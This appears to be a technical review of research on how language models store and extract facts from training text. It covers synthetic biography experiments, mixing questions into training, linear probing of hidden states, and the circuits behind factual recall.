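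Allen-Zhu and Li think the same effect probably occurs in models trained on real text, where some people appear on thousands of pages and others on one. Their results make this plausible, but the conditions of their experiment favoured the effect. The data included as many celebrities as people in the minority, and both groups had the same six attributes. On the web, obscure people far outnumber famous ones, and a page about a local official may have little in common with articles about a film star.

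The 2024 version of *Physics of Language Models* recommends rewriting pretraining data with small auxiliary models, especially for important facts that appear rarely. The rewriting model doesn't need to know the facts, because it can copy them from the text. Even shuffling sentences can help, but given the results for one and two shuffles, the training data should contain each text in more than one order. Replacing the original with a single shuffled copy could make its facts harder to retrieve.

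## Mixing questions into training

A model can also learn to retrieve facts from fixed text if it trains on questions and biographies at the same time. For the fixed text, *Physics of Language Models* (2023) reports held-out accuracy of 86.6% with mixed training and 9.7% with two-stage training. For the biographies written by Llama, the figures were 77.7% and 10.0%.

If Odette Marlow Finch is one of the held-out people, the model trains on the same biography of her under both methods and never on a question about her. The improvement must therefore come from mixing her biography with questions about other people during training. Similarly, in the celebrity experiment, varied biographies of one group made facts about another group retrievable.

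Allen-Zhu and Li also tried mixed training with reworded and shuffled biographies, but the variation made little difference. Mixing in questions and varying the text therefore seem to fix much the same problem.

Mixed training also helps models that already know English. In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models of 2.8 to 4 billion parameters on 10,000 invented people. Mixed training beat two-stage training by more than 38 percentage points. They trace this gap to differences in the models' gradients and hidden states.

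### The share of questions

If the main runs lasted as long as pretraining on biographies alone, training with questions as 80% of the tokens covered each biography about 108 times instead of 540. The resulting model could still retrieve far more facts than the one pretrained only on biographies.

Held-out accuracy rose with the share of questions, especially when the biographies varied little. The extra questions replaced biography text, which was the model's only source of facts about the held-out people. Accuracy still rose because the model had trouble retrieving facts rather than storing them, so the added practice with questions helped more than the reduced exposure to biographies hurt.

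Allen-Zhu and Li point out that only 2% of Llama's training tokens came from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Other web pages contain questions too, but the total share is unlikely to be near 80%. The 86.6% result came from mixed training in which questions dominated the data, and a small share of questions might achieve much less.

### The order in which the model learns

During mixed training, Allen-Zhu and Li tracked how well the model predicted the first token of each attribute, both in biographies and in answers. They measured this separately for the people with training questions and the held-out people. The four accuracies rose in this order:

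1. answers about people with training questions
2. biographies of the same people
3. biographies of the held-out people, after a delay
4. answers about the held-out people

The model read everyone's biographies equally often, so the questions must be the reason it learned the first group's biographies sooner.

A plausible explanation is that a question gives only a name and the kind of fact wanted, so the model has to learn to look up the fact from the name. Once it can do this for someone's birth city, it can use the same lookup to predict the city when that person's biography reaches "She grew up in". When it then learns that Finch grew up in Tucson, it can store the city under her name in the same way, and a question about her can retrieve it.

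The researchers say more generally that the model gradually aligns what it learned from the questions with the biographies. The order of the four accuracies fits the more detailed explanation but doesn't prove it, because accuracies don't show how the model finds a fact.

### Studying to pass the test

Allen-Zhu and Li compare the model to a student who studies for an exam by working through past ones and looking for the answers in a textbook. They call this "studying to pass the test" and consider it abnormal, because people arguably read the textbook first. Partly for this reason, they treat two-stage training as the more challenging test.

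The evidence that the model can extract facts still holds despite the comparison, because the test uses held-out people. A training method can also be useful without resembling human learning, and the researchers recommend including more question data in pretraining.

The questions about held-out people use the same six wordings that the model was trained on for 50,000 other people. The 86.6% therefore doesn't show that the model could answer a differently worded question about Finch's birth city, or give a kind of fact that the training questions didn't cover. There is reason to doubt that it could, since the model that Jang and colleagues trained on capitals stated in a single form could complete a paraphrase but not a list entry.

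### Questions before documents

Questions and biographies appeared in random order in the mixed data, so the experiment could not show whether their order matters. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, tested this on pretrained Llama 2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters.

The researchers used the opening sections of Wikipedia articles about 2023. The models were unlikely to have seen most of this content before. A language model wrote about five questions per article. The researchers set aside 256 film articles as a test set and used another 1,720 film articles for practice. The models trained on the test articles but not on the questions about them, so these articles correspond to the held-out people in the biography experiments.

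The table gives the percentage of test questions that the models answered exactly right.

| Training | 7 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 17.2 |
| Test articles only | 27.6 | 41.7 |
| All articles, then practice questions | 30.3 | 46.4 |
| All articles and practice questions mixed | 39.4 | 57.1 |
| Practice questions, then practice articles, then test articles | 32.5 | 54.6 |
| Practice questions and articles mixed, then test articles | 45.4 | 62.7 |
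| None, but with the article in the prompt | 72.2 | 78.2 |

Adding an initial stage of training on questions alone to the best method in the table raised the smaller model's score from 45.4% to 48.1%. The new score is two-thirds of what the untrained model scored when given the article.

Two-stage training did better here than in the biography experiments, although training on the articles alone accounted for most of its score. Jiang and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 had already learned to answer questions from memory because its pretraining data contained questions. Its scores after two-stage training were still low for a model that had nearly memorised the articles.

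They think starting with questions helps because documents present facts in a more complicated way than questions do. For example, the article on the film *Oppenheimer* includes the sentence "Editing was handled by Jennifer Lame", which doesn't name the film. A model already trained on questions about who edited a film may be more likely to connect Lame with *Oppenheimer* when it is trained on the article. The biographies pose a similar difficulty because they use pronouns after the first sentence.

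The researchers tested the explanation by placing the practice questions before or after their articles. In one version, the model saw all three repetitions of an article together and all three of its questions' repetitions together. The smaller model later scored 38.2% on the test articles when the questions came first and 27.2% when the articles came first.

In another version, the model went through the whole practice set three times, and the scores were much closer, at 45.9% and 43.2%. This makes sense if the model benefits from knowing the answers before it reads an article, because from the second pass onwards it had already seen the questions about every article, whether the questions or the articles came first within a pass.

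Jiang and colleagues also checked other explanations with the smaller model:

- **Forgetting:** when the model kept training on the test articles while it practised questions, it scored 30.2%, about the same as with ordinary two-stage training.
- **Practice with articles:** training on the practice articles without their questions, and then on the test articles, gave only 26.9%.
- **Attention to important words:** giving the words that appear in answers twice the weight of other words during training was also ineffective.

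Forgetting explains why the model did poorly when it trained on practice questions and practice articles in separate stages. Its accuracy on the questions fell from almost perfect to 30% while it trained on the articles, and mixing the two prevents this drop.

The best method starts with questions, connects them to the corresponding articles, and then moves on to new articles. The model in the 2023 experiment followed nearly the same order. Allen-Zhu and Li found that pattern abnormal, but it works well as a deliberate training plan.

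### What the model learns from questions

Practice with questions on some subjects also helps with questions on others. When Jiang and colleagues used practice articles and questions on subjects other than film, the smaller model scored 36.9% on the film test, compared with 23.6% for two-stage training on the same subjects.

After further training on synthetic biographies like Finch's, this model correctly answered 58.1% of the questions about the people, compared with 29.6% for a model that had not first trained on the practice questions. The practice questions were about Wikipedia articles, so they could not have supplied facts about invented people. On 93 questions from Google users about the test films, the improvement was smaller, from 21.5% to 29.0%.

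In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide more evidence that models learn a general skill from questions. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on equal amounts of generated questions about 265 documents, mostly fiction, and rewritten versions of those documents. The mixture worked better than either kind of text alone. The trained model scored 67.0% on a multiple-choice test, while the original model scored 65.3% when a search system supplied relevant passages.

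Some of this gain probably came from facts in the questions, which covered the same stories as the test. When Han and colleagues replaced them with questions about medical records, the model did worse, but still better than with the rewritten stories alone. The medical questions contained nothing about the stories, so the model must have learned something more general from them.

### When questions crowd out biographies

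Howe and Wingate (2026) found in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* that adding questions can also make a model worse at recalling biographies. They define "compartmentalization" as a model learning the same information separately for each form in which it appears. This wastes training and leaves less room for other information.

To create an extreme case, the researchers gave the model several copies of its vocabulary and encoded each stretch of text in one of them. The same word then becomes a different token in each copy, and the model starts with no indication that the tokens are related. With ordinary web text divided among eight vocabularies, a 42-million-parameter model needed about five times as many training steps to reach the same accuracy as with one. Models with up to about a billion parameters also learned more slowly and predicted text less well.

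The overhead disappeared when all copies of a word started training with the same vector, so the model was capable of sharing what it learned across copies. It did not do so when the copies started with random vectors.

Showing the model the same passage in two vocabularies didn't reliably help either. A 15-million-parameter model learned to translate between the vocabularies almost perfectly, but this improved its predictions of ordinary text only when there were eight vocabularies. A model can therefore learn that two forms correspond and still store their shared content more than once.

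Howe and Wingate then trained a 35-million-parameter model on both biographies of and questions about each of 15,000 invented people. Each attribute had ten phrasings in the biographies and ten in the questions. The table shows how often the model gave the right attribute when completing a biography.

| Training data | Biography recall (%) |
|---|---|
| Biographies only | 83.8 |
| Biographies and questions, separate vocabularies | 51.5 |
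| Biographies and questions, shared vocabulary | 18.8 |

Both models trained on questions answered nearly all of them correctly. The researchers conclude that the two formats compete for limited capacity and that questions take up more of it because they are less ambiguous. Separate vocabularies seem to protect the biographies from some of this competition.

Other differences may contribute. If all three models trained for the same number of steps, the two with questions in their training data trained less on biographies, which could explain part of the drop from 83.8%. It would not explain why separate vocabularies did better than a shared one, but the second vocabulary adds parameters to the model, which may account for some of that advantage.

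### Why the results differ

The 86.6% from 2023 is accuracy on questions about held-out people, while the 18.8% is accuracy in completing biographies, which measures storage. Howe and Wingate had no held-out people, so their model's near-perfect score on questions doesn't show whether it could extract facts from biographies.

The experiments also differ in their models, data and training settings.

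| | Allen-Zhu and Li | Howe and Wingate |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 35 million |
| People | 100,000 | 15,000 |
| People with training questions | Half | All |
| Biographies | One fixed text per person | Ten phrasings per attribute |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.00002 |
| Weight decay | 0.1 | None |

The difference between the two models still needs explaining. The 2023 model learned the answers first and then the biographies. The 2026 model learned the answers but mostly failed to use them in biographies, which is the reverse of the problem with fixed text.

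Questions about everyone should have made the biographies easier to learn, because the model already had every fact in its weights and only needed to use it in a second format. The share of people with questions is therefore unlikely to have caused the poor recall.

Capacity is a more likely cause, but the smaller model did not simply have too few parameters. It had about 2,300 per person, compared with 1,240 in the 2023 model. Many of these are in the token vectors, but its layers alone have about 9.4 million. Those layers could store 9.4 million bits at the 1 bit per parameter that the 2024 *Physics of Language Models* found for facts seen 100 times. If the attributes took about 47 bits per person, as in the original biographies, they would total only 0.7 million bits, so the model could have stored every attribute twice.

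The 2026 model seems to have used its capacity poorly. With biographies alone, it reached only 83.8% after seeing each fact about 5,780 times, while the 2023 model passed 99% after about 540. This may be partly because the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, was 50 times lower in the 2026 experiment. Howe and Wingate also chose the number of people so that the model could not easily memorise everything. Under those conditions, learning one format well may leave too little capacity for the other.

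*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* supports this explanation. When models were trained on biographies mixed with web text, a small increase in model size or in the share of biographies could take them from learning almost none of the biographies to learning most. The paper compares this to packing a knapsack, because a model with limited capacity minimizes its total prediction error by using that capacity for whatever reduces the error most. A model with capacity to spare can learn both kinds of text, while one near its limit may learn little of one of them.

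The lack of weight decay is a weaker explanation, because the biography experiment had only two formats. In the experiments with several vocabularies, weight decay helped the model benefit from translated passages when there were six or eight vocabularies, but not when there were five.

Howe and Wingate report the biography experiment for only one model size and learning rate, so their results can't separate these causes. Repeating the experiment with a higher learning rate would show whether the model could learn both formats. Leaving the questions about half of the people out of training would show whether the model can answer questions from biographies it recalls poorly.

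## First explanation: whether the fact is attached to the person's name

Allen-Zhu and Li attribute these results to whether the model links a fact to the person's name. They think that a model trained on fixed text can learn Odette Marlow Finch's employer without linking the employer to her name, while varied text pushes the model to make that link.

### The argument and its arithmetic

The explanation has three premises:

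1. Training rewards a model for using any clue in the earlier text that helps it predict the next token.
2. In fixed text, the earlier facts are such a clue, because the same facts always precede the one the model has to predict.
3. A question supplies the person's name and the kind of fact wanted, but none of the earlier facts.

If the model learned to produce "FedEx" from Finch's birth date, birth city and university, a question that gives only her name lacks the details the model learned to use.

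The second premise requires that the earlier facts identify the person, and a short calculation confirms that they do. With 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 birth cities, there are 13.44 million possible pairs. Any other person has a 1 in 13.44 million chance of matching Finch's pair, and there are 99,999 other people, so the probability that nobody matches it is

(1 − 1/13,440,000)^99,999 ≈ 0.993.

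About 99.3% of people in the dataset have a combination of birth date and city that nobody else has. Only two or three people share their birth date, city and university with someone else. Once a biography has given these three facts, a model could therefore complete the rest correctly for almost everyone, even with the name blanked out.

The birth city is a harder case because the birth date is the only fact before it. About 23% of people have a unique birth date, and a model that stored one city for each date would be right only about 52% of the time. But the wording also helps identify the person, because there are 46 templates for the birth date and 49 for the birth city. Together, the date and the wording allow up to 151 million combinations, enough to single out 99.9% of people.

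This arithmetic shows that a model can predict the fact without the name, but not that it does. Finch's name is also unique and always available to the model, and predicting "FedEx" from the name reduces training error just as much as predicting it from the birth date and city. The premises don't determine which of these the model learns, so Allen-Zhu and Li looked for the facts in its hidden states.

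### Reading facts at successive points in a biography

They used two probes. The first, which they call P-probing, measures how early in a biography each fact becomes readable.

The researchers freeze the weights of a model pretrained on biographies and give it a biography to process. They take the last layer's hidden state at six positions, each the last token before an attribute. In Finch's biography, the first position is "on" in "entered the world on" and the fifth is "at" in "held a position at".

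A linear classifier then predicts one of the attributes from that hidden state. For employers, it computes 263 weighted sums of the state's 768 numbers, one per company, and picks the company with the highest sum. The researchers train the classifier's weights, a small normalisation step and a rank-2 correction to the embedding layer, which helps the frozen model adapt to the new task. For employers, they train about 306,000 numbers and leave 124 million frozen. Doubling the rank of the correction made little difference, which suggests that the probe mostly relies on information already in the model.

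The probes are trained on half of the people. That is too few to learn 67,200 birth dates, so the birth date probe predicts only the month. The figures below are for predicting the first token of each attribute. Predicting whole attributes gave similar results, although accuracy was below 100% for long ones such as university names.

The table shows how often the probe could read the employer at four points in biographies with a fixed order of facts. A probe that always gave the most common first token would score 1.5%.

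| Biographies | Just before birth city | Just before university | Just before major | Just before employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 99.5 |
| Fixed text, name repeated | 53.1 | 52.5 | 55.5 | 99.3 |
| Two rewordings | 3.8 | 8.4 | 34.6 | 99.3 |
| Five rewordings, name repeated | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 100 |

With fixed text, the probe can't read the employer until the model is about to write it. With five biographies that are both reworded and shuffled, the probe reads all six attributes at least 99.8% of the time from the first position, when the model has processed only the name and a few words such as "entered the world on". Results were similar for the biographies written by Llama.

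Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that the fixed-text model uses "flawed logic", in which a birth date and a university lead to an employer. Their figures support part of this, since they show that the employer isn't readable from the name. But just before the major, the model has processed the birth date, birth city and university, which together identify almost everyone, and the probe still reads only 2.4% of employers. If those three facts were enough for the model to retrieve the employer, it should be readable by then.

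More likely, the fixed-text model doesn't retrieve the employer until it reaches words like "held a position at". The last layer's hidden state only has to contain what the model needs to predict the next token, so just before the major appears, it only has to contain the major. If so, the jump to 99.5% is largely the same finding as the storage result, since a model that is about to write "FedEx" must have "FedEx" in its hidden state.

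Reliance on earlier facts is easier to see in the reworded biographies. With two rewordings, the share of employers the probe can read rises from 3.8% to 34.6% as the birth city and university appear. With five, the probe reads 44.0% of universities before the birth date appears and 77.2% after it. Always giving the most common first token would score 37.0%, so the 44.0% is only 7 points above that baseline. Rewording may have this effect because the model can no longer rely on one exact phrase and has to identify the person, which the birth date helps it do.

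The last row of the table is a problem for the simple form of the argument. Those biographies keep the facts in a fixed order, so the birth date and city always come before the employer and still identify the person just as well. Yet the probe recovers 98.1% of employers at the first position, before any fact has appeared. Another good clue to the person's identity is therefore not enough to stop a model from linking facts to names.

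The argument still holds if its first premise is about which clue is easiest to learn. Rewording the text and repeating the name together seem to make the name the easiest clue, even though the earlier facts remain available. This version is more plausible but supports fewer predictions, because nobody has an independent measure of how easy each clue is to learn.

### Reading facts from the name alone

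Even the first position in a biography comes a few words after the name, and those words may affect what the probe can read. Allen-Zhu and Li noticed that the birth date could become easier to read after a phrase such as "was born on", and suggested that the model had linked the date to the structure of the sentence. With fixed text, the probe read the birth month correctly every time at this position, but the fine-tuned model answered only 33% of questions about birth dates correctly. A month is easier to get right than a full date, but the gap is large.

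Their second probe, Q-probing, removes the biography. The input is only a person's full name between a start token and an end token. The researchers again freeze the pretrained layers, and a separate linear classifier predicts each attribute from the last layer's hidden state at the end token. Because a bare name looks so unlike the training text, they allow a larger correction to the embedding layer, of rank 16. Raising the rank to 64 was unnecessary.

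This tests name binding more directly. If the probe can predict Finch's employer from her name alone, the model has linked the two before it processes any question.

Across the different kinds of training text, the name-only probe's accuracy on an attribute closely tracks how accurately fine-tuned models answer questions about that attribute for held-out people. Allen-Zhu and Li infer that a direct link between name and attribute is crucial to extraction, and that fine-tuning may be unable to create this link if pretraining has not.

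The position-based probe, read at its first position, shows a similar pattern. The table compares it with question accuracy.

| Biographies | Major, probe | Major, questions | Employer, probe | Employer, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five rewordings | 42.0 | 43.5 | 5.5 | 10.2 |
| Five shuffles | 72.5 | 64.9 | 97.0 | 90.5 |
| Five rewordings, name repeated | 99.3 | 96.1 | 98.1 | 91.9 |
| Five rewordings, shuffled | 100 | 97.7 | 99.9 | 95.1 |

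The probe usually scores a little higher, partly because it has to predict only one token. Shuffled biographies also help it, because each attribute comes first about a sixth of the time, and it is easy to predict when the model is about to write it. This matters most when there is little variation. With a single shuffle, the probe correctly predicts 19.2% of birth cities at the first position, but about 16.7 points of that would come from biographies that begin with the birth city. On the other biographies, it does hardly better than guessing.

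For employers in the first row, however, the fine-tuned model did better than the probe. It answered 10.2% of questions correctly, nearly twice the probe's accuracy. Fine-tuning evidently allowed the model to recover some employers that a linear classifier at that position missed.

The close match between the results of the name-only probe and the questions is less surprising given how similar the two procedures are. Both start from the same pretrained model, train a small addition on facts about half of the people, supply a name and test on the other half. Anything that makes one fail is therefore likely to make the other fail. The probe uses no question and does no processing beyond a weighted sum, so when it succeeds, it shows that the fact is already present at the name in a simple form. But it is closer to a second measurement of extractability than to an independent measurement of its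 cause.

### Clues that compete with the name

If models rely on the easiest clue, they should be slow to link an attribute to the person's name when another strong clue predicts it. Three of Allen-Zhu and Li's results are relevant to this prediction.

A person's work city follows from their employer. In fixed text, the probe's accuracy on the work city is no better than chance, at 13% to 15%, through the first four positions. It rises to 69.1% at the fifth, just before the employer, although the sentence about the work city hasn't begun. At this point the model is about to write an employer such as "FedEx", and a hidden state that contains "FedEx" gives a classifier much of what it needs to predict "Memphis".

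A probe can therefore predict one fact by using another that is correlated with it. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) demonstrates this on synthetic text, with hidden states that do not contain the probed property. When the property was uncorrelated with the model's main task, the probe's accuracy was about 50%, which is chance. Its accuracy rose with the correlation because the probe was using the main-task feature.

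The same difficulty affects the biographies with five rewordings and repeated names. At the first position, the probe reads the work city 58.8% of the time and each of the other five attributes, including the employer, at least 98.1% of the time. The fine-tuned model answers only 26.8% of questions about the work city. Work city is the only attribute that another one, the employer, fully determines, so some of the 58.8% may come from the employer rather than from a direct link between the name and the city. Shuffling the sentences as well raises the probe's accuracy on work city to 99.7% and the fine-tuned model's to 99.0%.

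The researchers also built a dataset of paired attributes. The birth date always comes directly before the birth city, the university before the major, and the employer before the work city. The three pairs can appear in any of six orders. Each person has one, two or five biographies with fresh wording. For each attribute, the researchers measured how the probe's performance varied with which of the other five attributes had already appeared.

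The second attribute in each pair was much easier to read once the first had appeared. Five biographies per person reduced this dependence but did not remove it. For Finch, the probe would have more trouble reading "Geology" before "Oberlin College" appears than after. About 333 people attended each university, so a model can't determine the major from the university alone and must combine it with the name or other parts of the text.

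The two sentences in a pair are always adjacent, so the only marked position between "Oberlin College" and "Geology" is the one where the model is about to write "Geology". If the model has stored the major, accuracy will be high there whether or not the university is a clue, which makes this result weaker than it first appears. The earlier positions are more informative. Even with five biographies per person, the second attributes remain harder to read there, whereas nearly everything is readable from the start when the five biographies are fully shuffled. The fixed pairing therefore seems to limit how well the second attributes are attached to the person's name, although the probe can't show that the model uses the university to find the major.

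Third, the BERT-style model did well on birth dates and majors but poorly on the other attributes. Allen-Zhu and Li built it by modifying their GPT-2 model so that every token could attend to tokens on both sides. They selected each word in the biographies with a probability of 15%, then hid 80% of the selected words, replaced 10% with random words and left 10% unchanged. The model had to predict the original words.

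The order of the facts should matter much less to this model, but other clues remain. When the program hides "Bellevue" in "Bellevue, WA", the state is still visible 86.5% of the time. In a question, the program hides the city and the state together, so the model has to rely on the name.

Mixed training was only slightly better than two-stage training for this model, and the name-only probe again matched the question results.

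The BERT-style experiment is good evidence for the first premise. In this experiment, the competing clue is the neighbouring word rather than the earlier facts, and the attributes the model fails on are the ones with informative neighbours. However, Allen-Zhu and Li arrived at the explanation after seeing the results. Removing the states from the biographies and training the model again would test it directly. If the explanation is right, the model should then learn to give single-word cities about as well as it gives majors.

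### From correlation to cause

A successful probe shows that a hidden state contains a fact, but the model may not use the information in that state. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) calls this disconnect between the probe and the original model a main limitation of the method.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example in which a probe can read a value that has no effect on the network's output. A small network adds three numbers, *i*, *j* and *k*. It computes three hidden values, *i* + *j*, *i* + *j* + *k* and *k*, then multiplies them by output weights of 0, 1 and 0. Given 2, 3 and 4, the hidden values are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe would read *i* + *j* perfectly from the first hidden value, but that value has an output weight of zero, so changing it from 5 to 500 would leave the output at 9.

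In the same way, a probe could read Finch's employer at her name even if the model finds it another way when it answers a question. For this reason, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then test with other methods, such as causal interventions.

Failed probes are also ambiguous. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, low accuracy may mean that the information is absent or that the probe is too weak to find it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that if every probe researchers try fails, this is strong but not conclusive evidence that the information is absent.

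Allen-Zhu and Li tried a narrow range of probes on the fixed-text models. They varied the size of the embedding correction, but all the main results come from linear classifiers on the last layer. These could miss a fact that is present at the name in a middle layer, or in a form that a linear classifier can't detect. *Inside-Out* (2025), which looks for facts that models know but don't express, trains a probe on every layer and keeps the best one. It also gives the model a question with a proposed answer, so the probe only has to judge whether the answer is correct. A probe of that kind might find facts in the fixed-text models that the name-only probe missed.

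In their summary, the researchers nevertheless describe three conditions as equivalent: the training text lacks variation, the model does not store the facts entirely on the people's names, and fine-tuning cannot make the facts extractable.

The first part does not hold for each person separately, because adding the celebrities' biographies tied the minority's facts more closely to their names even though the minority's own text did not change.

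The link between name binding and extractability is better supported. Across the kinds of training text that Allen-Zhu and Li tried, the two rise and fall together, with small exceptions such as the employers after five rewordings. But the same changes to the text could have caused both, and none of the experiments changed one while holding the other constant. Name binding may also not be sufficient, because the wording of the request matters too. In the experiment on capitals by Jang and colleagues, each training sentence stood alone and named the country, so there was no earlier fact to which the model could attach the capital instead. The model still failed to give the capital when the request was a list entry.

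The range of models is also narrow. Allen-Zhu and Li tested models with the GPT-2 and Llama architectures on questions, but probed only the GPT-2 architecture and its BERT-style variant. According to Zucchet and colleagues, earlier research established that small models trained on biographies store and use knowledge much as large ones do. That supports extending the account to larger models, but it doesn't replace probing larger models trained on fixed text.

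Zhang and colleagues' comparison of two-stage and mixed training gives some evidence from a larger model, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Each invented person had one biography, with the facts in a fixed order. If the model relies on earlier facts, accuracy should fall as more of them come between the name and the answer. The table shows held-out accuracy for each fact, in the order of the biography.

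| Training | Birth date | Birth city | University | Job | Employer | Blood type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, two-stage | 78.9 | 47.8 | 21.7 | 19.1 | 16.4 | 31.3 |
| Llama, mixed | 89.0 | 89.4 | 79.4 | 74.5 | 64.8 | 51.3 |
| Pythia, two-stage | 9.2 | 17.2 | 7.5 | 6.6 | 3.1 | 19.7 |

With two-stage training, the Llama model's accuracy falls steadily from the birth date to the employer. Blood type is an exception, but it has only eight possible values, so guessing would be right about one time in eight. The alternative clue is strong almost from the beginning of these biographies because, with only 10,000 people, about 86% have a birth date that nobody else has.

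The results for Pythia, another pretrained model, fit this explanation less well. Its accuracy was lower for birth dates than for birth cities, although the birth date comes straight after the name.

Zhang and colleagues explain the decline differently. They propose that the model represents a person and a kind of fact differently after a long biography than after a short question, and that the difference grows with distance from the name. Later facts would be harder to retrieve under either explanation, so the accuracies don't show which is correct.

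### What an intervention would have to show

Researchers could test what the fixed-text model relies on without access to its hidden states. They could replace the birth date and birth city in Finch's biography with another person's, leave her name in place, and see which university the model predicts. It would be relying on the name if it answered Oberlin College, and on the earlier facts if it gave the other person's university. Changing the wording of the sentences in a separate test would show how much the model depends on exact phrases. A model trained on varied text should answer Oberlin College in every version.

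Testing whether a model uses the facts represented at a person's name requires changing its hidden states. *Slot Machines* (2026) does this for facts stated in a prompt. The tall person is Alice in one prompt and Carol in another. The researchers copy hidden states from the second prompt into the first and check whether the model names Carol as the tall person. A similar experiment on learned facts would copy the hidden states at another person's name into a question about Finch.

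A change in the answer would not be enough, though, because the hidden states at a name also identify the person. Copying them could make the model answer about someone else under almost any theory of where it stores the facts. The intervention would have to change only the part that encodes one attribute. If researchers altered Finch's birth city in the hidden state at her name, the model should give the new city when asked where she was born, and still give FedEx as her employer. If they removed the birth city from that hidden state, the model should no longer be able to say where she was born, but should still be able to name her employer.

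These tests would show that a model trained on varied text uses name binding. To explain why a model trained on fixed text fails, researchers would also have to add the missing link and see whether the model then answers correctly. They could insert the varied-text model's representation of "Tucson, AZ" into the fixed-text model's hidden state at Finch's name, then ask that model for her birth city. Models that start from different random weights may encode the same city differently, so the two models would probably need to share most of their training.

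If the fixed-text model then answered correctly, the lack of name binding would be a good explanation for its failure; if not, something else would be preventing the correct answer. The experiment on capitals is an example of the second outcome, although it replaced whole hidden states rather than a single fact. When Jang and colleagues replaced the hidden state at the country's name in a failing request with one from another source, accuracy stayed at zero. When they replaced the hidden state just before the answer with one from a successful request, accuracy rose to 96.3%.

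## How a lookup keyed to names forms during training

After training on varied text, a model's hidden state at a person's name contains facts about that person. Researchers have traced how trained models add these facts to the hidden state and retrieve them, and how this lookup develops during training.

### How a trained model recalls a fact

Suppose a model has learned where Odette Marlow Finch works and has to continue the sentence "Odette Marlow Finch held a position at". Experiments on models trained on ordinary text suggest that it reaches "FedEx" in three steps:

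1. Early attention layers bring the parts of the name together at its last token.
2. Feed-forward layers at that token add what their weights store about the person, such as her birth city, major and employer.
3. Later attention layers pick out the employer and carry it to the end of the text, where the model predicts the next token.

The model has to combine the parts of the name because no single part identifies Finch. In Allen-Zhu and Li's data, about 100 people share each last name.

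Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in *Fact Finding* (2023) that this combining happens early. They studied a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters and 1,500 athletes whose sport (baseball, basketball or American football) it gave correctly. They removed the text before the name and replaced the output of every attention layer after the first two with its average, so that later layers couldn't pass specific information between tokens. They could still read the sport at the last token of the name for up to 94% of the athletes, compared with about a third by guessing. The model evidently looks up an athlete's sport even without any text about sport.

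In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) found evidence that feed-forward layers supply the facts. They ran a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 on incomplete sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then ran it again with random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle". Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored selected internal values from the first run. Restoring feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs at the same token.

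In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) examined how a fact gets from the name to the answer. They blocked attention from the last position to the name, a few neighbouring layers at a time. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the sentence cut it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The model therefore seems to identify the kind of fact needed before it retrieves that fact from the name.

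These steps simplify what happens in real models. Geva and colleagues found that attention layers produced the answer in 68.2% of cases and feed-forward layers in 31.3%, with some overlap. They also found that some attention layers store facts in their own weights. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), early feed-forward layers are key to recall in GPT-type models, but models based on Qwen, a family of open Chinese models, rely more on attention. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes recall as several mechanisms whose effects add up.

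### Biographies that never repeat

Zucchet and colleagues studied how the lookup develops by training models on invented people, usually 64,000 of them. Most of the models had 44 million parameters. The researchers changed Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies in several ways:

- **Wording and order:** the program writes a new biography every time it selects a person, using 20 templates per attribute and a random sentence order.
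- **Names:** every sentence repeats the full name.
- **Position of the fact:** the name and the words that identify the attribute always come before the value, as in "Odette Marlow Finch holds a degree in Geology".
- **Cities:** the city where a person lives no longer depends on their employer.

These changes let the researchers measure knowledge throughout training without stopping to fine-tune the model on questions. By the time the model has to predict "Geology", it has the same information a question would provide. For the tests, they held back five more templates per attribute for each person.

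A standard run has 16,000 steps with 128 biographies per step, or about 32 biographies per person. By comparison, training in the 2023 experiment went through each fixed text about 540 times.

### A plateau before the model learns any individual facts

To tell when a model begins to learn about individuals, Zucchet and colleagues compared its prediction error with that of an ideal model that uses how common each value is but no information about any particular person. For a major, which is one of 100 equally likely values, the ideal model's error is ln 100, or about 4.6.

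Training went through three phases:

1. The model quickly learned which values suit each attribute. It could complete "holds a degree in" with a major, but not with the right one for that person.
2. Its error then stayed at the baseline for a long time.
3. Finally, it began to learn which values belonged to which people.

The plateau lengthened almost linearly with the number of people. Doubling the number of people halves how often each one appears in training, so the plateau ends after roughly the same number of biographies per person. This supports the researchers' suggestion that the model needs several biographies of someone before it can detect that the values are specific to that person.

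The plateau is unlikely to be specific to one training setup, since the three phases also appeared with other learning rates, batch sizes and weight decay strengths, and in models with up to 400 million parameters. Zucchet and colleagues note that Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) found a similar pattern in a much simpler model with a single linear attention layer.

### Why the model is slow to store facts under names

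The model's attention changes during the plateau, even though the error stays nearly constant. Zucchet and colleagues tested whether this change eventually allows the model to learn facts.

The researchers first trained a reference model and saved copies of it at different stages of training. They then trained a second model from the same starting weights, but made it use the attention patterns of one of the saved copies. These patterns determine how much each token draws on each earlier token. The rest of the second model trained as usual.

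When the patterns came from a copy saved after the plateau, the second model had no plateau. Later copies generally helped more, and most of the improvement came from changes during the plateau.

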